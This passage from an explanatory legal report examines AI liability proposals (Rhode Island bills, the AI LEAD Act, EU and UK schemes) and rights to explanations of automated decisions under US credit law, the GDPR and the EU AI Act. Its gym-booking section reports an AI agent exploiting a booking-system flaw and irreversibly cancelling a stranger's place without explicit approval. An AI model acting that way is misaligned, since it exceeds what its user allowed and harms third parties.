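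He also doubts that judges would impose strict liability on their own. The current Restatement excludes activities in common use from the abnormally dangerous category, and courts have generally refused to apply that category to sellers of dangerous things such as guns. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington also calls it unlikely that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. A strict rule would therefore probably have to come from a legislature.

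Ramakrishnan wants the phishing victims to have some recourse. When a model plainly malfunctions, for example by acting like a criminal, he would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Courts have long allowed this inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm. In this narrow class of cases his position is fairly close to Weil's, but he would let a developer avoid liability by persuading the jury that it took every reasonable precaution, while Weil would make the developer pay anyway.

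*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes another way to make claims easier to prove, which is to treat missing or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect. This could shift the burden of proof to whoever should have kept the logs.

Ramakrishnan's deeper worry is that any reliance on lawsuits discourages developers from looking for harmful behaviour in their models and publishing what they find. An internal report showing that a model steals data, for example, is excellent evidence against the company that wrote it. Since society depends on developers to discover these risks, he considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse, and he wants the government or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

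This problem seems worse under negligence, the rule he prefers, because the report proves that the company knew about the flaw, which may decide the case. A strictly liable company pays whether or not it knew, so it gains less by staying ignorant and can save money by finding the flaw early. Strict liability doesn't remove the problem, though, because the report could still help prove that the model caused the harm or support punitive damages. Neither rule requires anyone to publish such a report.

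Industry groups object that developers can't see what others do with their models. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) told legislators that a developer has "little to no visibility or control" over a deployer's use, and that each company should answer for the step it controls. The first point is largely true of a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, but much less true of one that runs the model on its own servers and receives every request.

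Strict liability gives developers an incentive to invest in safety, because a developer that pays for every injury saves money on each one it prevents. TechNet (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, argued that strict liability would remove that incentive, but what it would remove is the legal protection that developers get from following good practice.

### Two Rhode Island bills

Weil's idea has come closest to becoming law in Rhode Island, though still not very close. In January 2025, Representative Lauren Carson and two colleagues introduced H5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025). Senator Victoria Gu sponsored a Senate version, S358, which Weil helped design. In February 2026, Carson introduced H8052 (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), which has the same title as H5224 and much of the same wording but differs in important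 ways.

H5224 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with copies and cheap adaptations of them. An adaptation costing between $1 million and $10 million seemed to fall into neither category, presumably by accident. TechNet (2025) called the cost threshold arbitrary and predicted it would soon be outdated. That prediction is plausible because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation.

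H8052 set no threshold for who counted as a developer, so the term covered anyone who trained an AI system or fine-tuned an existing one by training it further on new data. PRA Group, a company that buys unpaid consumer debts, correctly complained in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026) that the bill reached businesses outside the AI industry. A small lender that fine-tuned a model on its own letters would have been as exposed to liability as OpenAI.

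H5224 would have made developers strictly liable only for injuries to a "non-user", and only for harm that would count in an ordinary negligence claim. H8052 refers to "all injuries" and never mentions non-users, so it would have extended strict liability to people who chose the system. Weil's best argument does not support that extension. The Business Coalition's letter against H8052 still described it as a bill about non-users. Both bills exclude defamation, so neither would have helped a business like Wolf River Electric.

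Under either bill, the developer is liable only if its AI system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it. The developer's own care is no defence. This is closer to an employer's liability for its staff than to a blasting company's liability for flying rubble. If a driverless car hits someone whom no careful driver could have avoided, the developer owes nothing.

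Fraud and many other wrongs require a state of mind, so the bills presume that the system had whatever state of mind a jury would infer from the same actions by a person, unless the developer persuades the jury otherwise. TechNet objected that this treats software as if it were human. But jurors can apply the presumption without believing that a program has intentions. If the bills left it out, a developer could defeat every fraud claim by pointing out that software can't intend to deceive anyone.

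The bills also clear the developer if somebody else was to blame. Under H5224, the strict liability claim fails if the user, or an intermediary that modified the model or built software around it, could reasonably have anticipated the conduct. Under the newer H8052, the claim fails if the conduct resulted from the user's or intermediary's negligence. This wording is better for victims because a user can foresee a tiny risk and still act reasonably in taking it. Under H5224, the victim of such a user might have had no claim against anyone.

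The defences became much worse for victims between H5224 and H8052. In both bills the developer has a defence if the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or if it merely performed badly in a way that would not be a tort or crime for a human. In H5224 these are defences "to strict liability", and they add little, since the victim must already prove conduct that would be wrongful in a human. H8052 turns them into an "absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". That change would mainly weaken claims that people already have.

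Suppose the Waymo collision had happened in Providence with H8052 in force. Waymo says that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl harder than its car did. If a jury accepted this as proof that the car met the human standard, Waymo could defeat her product liability claim too, even if a slightly slower design would have avoided the collision. She could then lose an existing claim because of a bill meant to help injured people sue. The bill's defences also refer to a "covered model", a term H8052 took from H5224 without its definition. A court might read the term as any AI system, or decide that the defences apply to nothing.

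None of these bills became law. The House Judiciary Committee recommended holding H5224 for further study on 11 February 2025, the day of its hearing (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025). A Senate committee did the same with S358 that March. H8052 received the same recommendation on 26 March 2026 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, July 2026) listed the House's AI injury bill among the session's failures.

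### The gym booking

In August 2026 Australian media reported a small example of such harm, involving a Melbourne man, Andrew, who had asked his AI assistant to get him into a morning gym class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent exploited a security flaw to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allows. Andrew then asked it to improve his position on a waiting list. The agent found that customers could cancel each other's places, and it removed a stranger. The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), adds that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

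If the same events happened in Rhode Island and H8052 applied, the developer would be Anthropic, since the agent ran on its model Claude, according to OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026).

The company that runs the booking system could probably show wrongful conduct, because tampering with someone else's computer data without authorisation is a crime in Rhode Island. Anthropic could argue that customers were authorised because the system lets any of them cancel any booking, but a person who used that gap to jump a queue would know she wasn't supposed to. Under the presumption about states of mind, a jury could treat the agent as having known this too.

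Andrew's own conduct is more of an obstacle. His request for a class was innocent. But once the agent had booked him months ahead, he had some warning that it ignored limits, and he then asked it to move him up the list, which meant overtaking other people. Anthropic could argue that he intended that result, or was at least careless to entrust the request to this agent. The company therefore has a better claim over the early bookings than over the cancellation.

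The software around the model would also complicate the booking company's claim. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the assistant was an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw lets a model take actions on a user's behalf, so its makers would probably count as an intermediary that "scaffolded" the system. If they negligently gave agents too much freedom, Anthropic would not be liable under H8052, and the booking company would have to pursue OpenClaw's makers under ordinary law. The bill appears to make the victim prove that neither Andrew nor the intermediary was at fault, which is hard when both are strangers.

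If the company overcame these obstacles, the defences shouldn't defeat its claim. No competent human assistant would delete a stranger's place, and the agent acted wrongfully rather than just doing its job badly. The company could then claim the cost of investigating and repairing its records, though a court might well reduce the award because the company left the gap open.

The customer the agent pushed aside has a weaker claim, because she lost a place on a waiting list, not a place in the class. Ordinary negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, and a place in a queue is probably not property. H8052 might help her in theory, because it requires only that the conduct match a crime and doesn't define "injuries". H5224 would have helped her less, since it required the kind of harm that supports a negligence claim.

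Even if her claim is valid, it is worth almost nothing. If the class cost $25 and she had one chance in three of getting in, she lost about $8, which is less than the cost of filing a suit. If agents did this to a million people, they would lose about $8 million in total, and there might still be no lawsuit. On a waiting list for surgery, the same act could harm a patient's health, which would give her a strong reason to sue.

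### Three other proposals

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. In the US Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), which adapts product liability to AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

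| Proposal | Who pays | Who may sue | Are deployers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers, each for the whole loss | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm, alone or in a class action; the attorney general | No, unless they are affiliates of a frontier developer. Other laws still apply to them |
| AI LEAD Act | Usually the developer, for careless or defective design, poor warnings or broken promises about the product | Individuals, classes, and federal and state attorneys general | Yes, if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse the system, or if the developer can't be made to pay |
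| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault under national law | The injured person, her heirs or insurer, or someone acting for several victims | Yes, for their own fault |

The model bill is the strictest of the three, but it applies only to disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption to critical infrastructure. It has no general exception for misuse, so a developer could be liable for an attack that a terrorist planned with its model. It also bars contracts from limiting these claims or sending them to arbitration.

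Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for dangerous capabilities partly because courts would struggle to say which capabilities count. The model bill largely avoids this problem by basing liability on the size of the harm, but that creates an odd result for victims. If a model causes an explosion that kills 99 people, their families have no claim under the death threshold, but one more death would give all the families a claim. The bill can also count deaths across a company's models over twelve months, so a family that lost one person might have to prove that the models caused 99 other deaths. The booking company and the displaced customer would get nothing under the bill.

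A disaster that large could also bankrupt the developer, and the model bill doesn't require insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes a middle position, in which developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, and nobody else would be liable for those accidents.

The AI LEAD Act covers ordinary injuries, and it is closer to Ramakrishnan's approach than to Weil's. A claimant who alleges a defective design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. But a jury may infer a defect, without proof of a specific one, if the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The bill also has a strict liability provision for unreasonably dangerous products, which applies even if the claimant never bought anything from the developer. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes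 a deployer under the bill as someone who uses AI for personal or commercial purposes. Andrew would therefore be a deployer, and he would be liable if he had intentionally misused the agent.

A deployer would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would help a person hurt by an American company's use of a foreign model. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

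The EU proposal kept the fault requirement but made fault easier to prove. If a provider or deployer of a high-risk system refused to hand over relevant evidence, an injured person could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing for damages. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care and, in some cases, that the breach had caused the AI system's output. Unlike Directive 2024/2853, which replaced the EU's product liability rules, the proposal could have applied to the hospital that chose a dangerous setting for its sepsis software. It could also have helped job applicants whose national law compensates discrimination, since recruitment systems count as high-risk. Of the three proposals, it came closest to creating a duty to explain, though only for people with a damages claim.

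### When the insurer pays first

Britain already has a rule for one kind of AI that spares victims from proving fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road in Great Britain, the insurer must pay anyone who is injured or whose property is damaged as a result, with a few exceptions for property such as the vehicle itself. The victim doesn't have to show that the car was defective or that anybody was careless. Because the claim is against the insurer, she also doesn't have to choose between suing the developer and suing the deployer.

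If the Santa Monica accident had happened in Britain, the girl's lawyer would not have to argue that the software should have driven more slowly past the school. The insurer could still argue that the child running out, not the car, caused the accident, and ask a judge to reduce her damages for carelessness. British judges rarely reduce a nine-year-old's damages by much, if at all.

After paying the victim, the insurer can claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer, which has engineers and lawyers, then has to answer the hard questions about software and defects, while the victim already has her compensation. If the owner made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer can refuse to pay the owner, but it must still pay an injured pedestrian and can then recover that money from the owner.

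The scheme depends on compulsory insurance, number plates and police reports, which already existed for cars. Legislators could require developers of AI agents to buy insurance, as Weil suggested in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but the woman removed from the gym's waiting list would first have to learn that an agent had removed her and whose agent it was.

The 2018 Act originally applied only to vehicles listed by the transport secretary, who had listed none by the time Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The 2024 Act replaces the list with an authorisation system, which the government has said it plans to have fully working in the second half of 2027.

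## Who can demand an explanation of an AI decision?

Someone refused a loan, a job or a phone contract because of a score usually has no injury for compulsory insurance to cover, and she needs the reason for the refusal before she can tell whether anything went wrong. US lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s. EU data protection law gives a broader right to an explanation, which two recent court rulings have strengthened. The EU AI Act adds another right, but it has no practical effect yet.

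The claim is mostly against the deployer, such as the lender or employer, although one of the EU rulings extends it to companies that calculate scores for others. These laws require an explanation but do not impose a duty to make the system safe.

### American adverse-action notices

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is one of two federal statutes that require companies to write to people they turn down. It applies when a company refuses someone credit, insurance, a tenancy or a job wholly or partly because of a consumer report, which is a file or score from a credit bureau or background-check firm. The company must name the firm that supplied the report and tell the person that she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. If the company relied on a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The Act does not require the company to explain why it made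 its decision.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

The regulation's official commentary describes ways for a lender to derive reasons from a score. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. For example, an applicant might get 18 points for payment history against an average of 35, 22 for length of residence against 30, and 40 for income against 45. She falls short by 17, 8 and 5 points, so the lender would list payment history first and length of residence second.

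The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough. But it can't leave out a principal reason just because the reason seems odd. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. Identifying the principal reasons is harder with a machine-learning model, because the inputs interact and have no separate point scores. The lender has to estimate how much each input mattered, and different methods can rank the inputs differently.

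An applicant can sue a lender that breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, including its requirement to give reasons for an adverse decision. She can seek her losses, her legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In federal court, she must also show concrete harm, as *TransUnion* requires.

A person who doesn't receive a notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act usually can't sue over it. In 2003 Congress added a subsection requiring a different notice, for borrowers who get worse terms than others. The subsection says that the Act's provisions on private lawsuits do not apply to breaches of "this section". In *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), a federal appeals court applied those words to every notice duty in the section, not just the new one. Most courts have done the same, which leaves enforcement to government officials.

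Job applicants are better off because a different section of the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of her background report and a summary of her rights before rejecting her because of the report. Courts have generally allowed suits under that section. In *Long v. SEPTA* (2018), Philadelphia's transit agency had rejected applicants because of drug convictions without showing them their reports. An appeals court let them sue over the missing reports, even though the reports were accurate, because applicants can use a report to put their records in context. It did not let them sue over the missing summaries, since they had evidently learned their rights in time to file the case.

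The applicants who sued Eightfold want the courts to treat its candidate scores as consumer reports. If they succeed, an employer that relies on such a score will have to show it to an applicant before rejecting her.

### What remains of the federal guidance on AI lending

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a circular on complex algorithms. The bureau took the view that lenders must give specific reasons whatever technology they use, even if their model is too opaque to explain. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day and explained how lawyers can still use them in court.

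The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circular only interpreted the law. The statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and neither has an exception for software. In July 2026, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported that the bureau was again telling lenders that proprietary and machine-learning models do not relieve them of their disclosure duties. It is unclear whether this was a new document or a restatement of the 2022 position, but an applicant's right to reasons is the same in either case.

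A bigger change is that Regulation B no longer refers to disparate impact, which affects what she can do with the reasons. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), which adds that courts may not accept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretation. Suppose a lender tells a Black applicant that it refused her because of her length of residence, and she can show that this factor excludes far more Black than white borrowers. The lender will now argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't forbid using it.

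### The GDPR and decisions without a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than credit. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where national or EU law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must let the person get a human involved, give their point of view and contest the decision.

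Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked. If it doesn't, the person can complain to a data protection authority or go straight to court. They can also claim compensation, including for distress, if they prove that the breach harmed them.

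Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase appears only in recital 71, which is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people are entitled only to general information about how a system works. Others read the same text more broadly. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the law professor Margot Kaminski, who considers Article 22(3) a form of "algorithmic due process". It also notes that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank clerk really considers each application and can depart from the score, the article doesn't apply.

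### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

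In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score significantly affected OQ before any bank employee saw it.

The CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning to avoid a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Judge Lin dealt with a similar gap in *Mobley* by treating the supplier as the employer's agent.

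The SCHUFA ruling doesn't cover every developer. SCHUFA was a controller and held its own files on the claimant, OQ. A supplier that scores CVs only on an employer's instructions is normally a processor under the GDPR, so a job applicant has to send her request to the employer. A lender can also argue that the score was only one of several things it considered, and the borrower will rarely have evidence to disprove this.

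*SCHUFA* also made such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Germany has a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. She complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. Yet the score it sent her implied very good credit.

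In October 2019 an Austrian court found this inadequate. The agency added nothing, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the judge appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given CK for each factor, and scores it had calculated for other people in the six months before and after hers.

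In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025, available free on BAILII), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation". People need to understand the reasons for a decision to exercise their right under Article 22(3) to contest it. The controller must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to see which of her data it used and how, even if the system is complex.

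The court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court said it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score behind the refusal differed from the one it had sent CK.

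The agency had relied on an Austrian law that normally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled such blanket exclusions incompatible with the GDPR. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes this as a case-by-case decision. A judge might see the formula while CK never does, which would leave her having to trust the judge, or an expert, to check whether the explanation is true.

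### Two replies to a refused customer

Suppose a phone company turns down a customer because of a low score, and she asks the credit agency why. This reply would fail the test:

> Your credit score did not meet the phone company's requirements. We calculate scores with an advanced statistical model that gives equal weight to several socio-demographic characteristics. The details of the model are a trade secret.

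This one should pass, if it is true:

> When you applied for a contract at €10 a month, the phone company asked us for a score. We gave you 41 out of 100, and the phone company's system automatically refuses anyone below 50. We used three pieces of information. An electricity supplier reported in March that you had not paid a bill of €86, which lowered your score by 15 points. You have lived at your address for four months, which lowered it by 6 points compared with someone who has lived there for two years. Households in your postcode pay their bills slightly later than average, which lowered it by 2 points. Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 56 and the phone company would have accepted you. Changing the other two things would have raised your score only to 49. If you send us proof that the bill is wrong or that you have paid it, we will correct our records and your score. You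 can also ask the phone company to have a member of staff review the refusal, and tell that person why you disagree.

The first reply doesn't identify any of her data, and the agency can't keep its model secret just by saying so in a letter. Attaching the formula wouldn't fix the reply. The second reply shows her which entry to check and what difference it made. It also shows that she lost points for her neighbours' habits, which she may want to challenge even though it didn't decide the outcome.

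The CJEU's remark about different data suggests that a letter stating only what would have changed the result might be enough. That would suit machine-learning models, because a company can rerun the model with one input changed even if it can't give each input a fixed number of points. But the company would choose which changes to mention and could easily leave out the postcode.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

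The EU AI Act has its own right to an explanation. Lawmakers added it late in the drafting, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). The right covers any person subject to a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on her, and she must consider its impact harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

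Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. It also covers critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes that area. Article 86 is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A system in one of the listed areas can also fall outside the high-risk category if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, notes that the provider makes that assessment itself.

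Article 86 is much broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A recruiter who reads every CV but starts from an AI ranking would still owe rejected applicants an explanation. The article is narrower in that it gives no right to contest the decision or have a human review it.

The duty to explain may also reopen the gap that *SCHUFA* closed, because it falls on the deployer that takes the decision. A phone company that only receives a score from a credit agency may not be a deployer of the agency's system, and the agency doesn't decide who gets a contract. CK would probably still have to rely on the GDPR.

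Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but doesn't mention courts. Under *Sandoval*, individuals almost certainly couldn't enforce such a right in the United States. In *Muñoz* (2002), however, the CJEU held that a trader could bring civil proceedings to enforce an EU regulation on fruit labelling that didn't provide for such suits. Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose EU law rights are violated. A national court would therefore probably order a deployer to explain its decision, but claimants may first have to litigate whether they can sue.

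### Does Article 86 apply before December 2027?

The 2026 amendment postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, but Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. That is the Act's general start date, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the amendment did not change it. The new Article 113, as published on EUR-Lex, moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows that Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under the heading "Remedies", so this postponement does not cover it.

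A person who relied on Article 86 today would still almost certainly lose. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. Another provision defeats the reasonable counterargument that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which has not been postponed, and that lawmakers could have delayed Article 86 too.

The amended Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed rules start on 2 December 2027. Apart from the Act's prohibitions, the regulation applies to operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Any system that helps to decide something about a person before then is already in service, and earlier design changes don't count. The right to an explanation in Article 86 therefore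 has no practical effect until 2 December 2027.

Many people will wait longer, because Recital 39 of the amendment extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. If an employer licenses a recruitment system in 2029 that another company first put into service in 2026, and its design hasn't changed significantly, rejected applicants will get no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppliers update AI products often, so much will depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

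A court could limit the exemption by reasoning that it is meant to spare companies a redesign, which answering a letter doesn't require. But the text exempts operators from the regulation as a whole. Digital rights groups object in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the delay also rewards companies for putting systems on the market before the deadline.

People can still use the GDPR in the meantime, although it may change too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting controllers refuse access requests that people make abusively, for purposes other than protecting their data. If the proposal passes, a controller might refuse a request on this ground when a rejected applicant is looking for evidence of discrimination. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the proposal was still before the European Parliament.

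### Platform workers, Britain and South Korea

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app. A platform must explain any decision that an automated system takes "or supports", so a manager's approval doesn't remove the duty. If the platform suspends a worker's account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the time the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if correction is impossible. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and where a government is late, couriers face the same problem as people claiming under the product liability directive.

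By contrast, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to take most significant decisions automatically since February 2026, without needing one of the old exceptions. The general restriction now covers decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. People still have a right to information about the decision, to human intervention and to contest the result, but only if no human was meaningfully involved. The Act also lets judges inspect disputed information before deciding whether the person who asked for it may see it, much like the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet*. UK courts may take account of that ruling and *SCHUFA*, but neither binds them because both came after Brexit.

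Unlike the EU Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines an "affected person", as someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects. Affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final output, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. A company could use this limit to avoid explaining its most complex models, an excuse the CJEU rejected. The Act doesn't give people an express right to sue for the explanation, and the government has promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

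| Law | Who must explain | Does the duty apply if a human decides? | Can the person sue for a missing explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The lender | Yes | Yes |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Whoever relied on a consumer report | Yes | Mostly no, but job applicants can sue over a missing report |
| GDPR (EU) | The controller, including a company whose score is decisive | No, if the human's role is meaningful | Yes |
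| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The deployer | Yes | Probably, from December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | The platform | Yes | Yes, under national law |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | The controller | No, if the human's role is meaningful | Yes |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Operators of high-impact AI | Yes | No express right |

### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

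Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. They argued that most people lack the time and expertise to use one, and that regulators may become less vigilant because the right exists. For example, an American borrower told that a lender's decision was based on "length of residence" may have a truthful explanation but little idea how to act on it.

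An individual explanation is also poor evidence of discrimination. In the earlier example of software that passed 30% of men and 18% of women, every rejected woman could receive an accurate explanation of her own rejection without learning either figure. An explanation helps only if it contains something incriminating. If an employer had told Derek Mobley that his 1995 degree lowered his ranking, he would have had much better evidence of age bias than a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

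*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* makes a related criticism, using credit scoring as its example. It argues that the software methods that generate explanations are inadequate and that courts should interpret "explanation" more broadly. That seems right, because a person contesting a refusal has to argue about whether the lender was entitled to refuse her, and a list of influential inputs doesn't settle that. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that each explanation come with a standard plain-language card that also describes the explanation's limitations. A deployer could use the cards to answer requests under Article 86, which would help a small employer that doesn't understand the software it bought.

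Explanations are most useful when the problem is a wrong fact. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports. About 26% found an error that might matter, and half of those (13% of all participants) ended up with a different credit score after disputing what they found. Nobody had to understand the scoring model. The participants had expert help, though, so people who receive only a letter would probably do worse.

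Organised claimants can do more. Drivers backed by a campaign group sued Uber in the Netherlands under the GDPR after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain them. That October another judge ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply properly.

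Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), accept that transparency alone achieves little and argue for a right to challenge the decision itself. On that view, the value of an explanation depends on the procedure that follows it. American credit card disputes work reasonably well because federal law sets the bank a deadline and stops it from collecting the disputed amount while it investigates. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people contest a decision but sets no comparable procedure, and an employee of the company that made the decision can review it. The Platform Work Directive's two-week limit is closer to the credit card rules. CK won her first court ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still in court over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

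## Can affected people make a regulator act?

Someone who can't sue under a statute has to rely on the officials who enforce it. A rejected applicant in Colorado will depend on the attorney general, and CK's dispute over her phone contract began with a complaint to a regulator. Besides complaining, an outsider may have a right to take part in the regulator's proceeding, to have a court review what the regulator did, or to sue the company in the regulator's place.

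Joining a regulator's proceedings and asking a court to review its decisions both put pressure on the regulator, whether it is dealing with a developer or a deployer. Where affected people can sue in the regulator's place, the defendant is whichever company broke the rule. All three routes can enforce a duty of safety or a duty to explain, because the duty comes from the underlying statute. American law has the best examples of outsiders joining hearings and suing polluters, but American courts rarely review a regulator's decision to do nothing. European courts do review such decisions, at least in data protection.

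### The viewers of WLBT

In 1955 people complained that WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, had cut off a network programme on race relations while a lawyer for the civil rights organisation NAACP was on air, and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, renewed WLBT's licence in 1958 because it considered the failures isolated.

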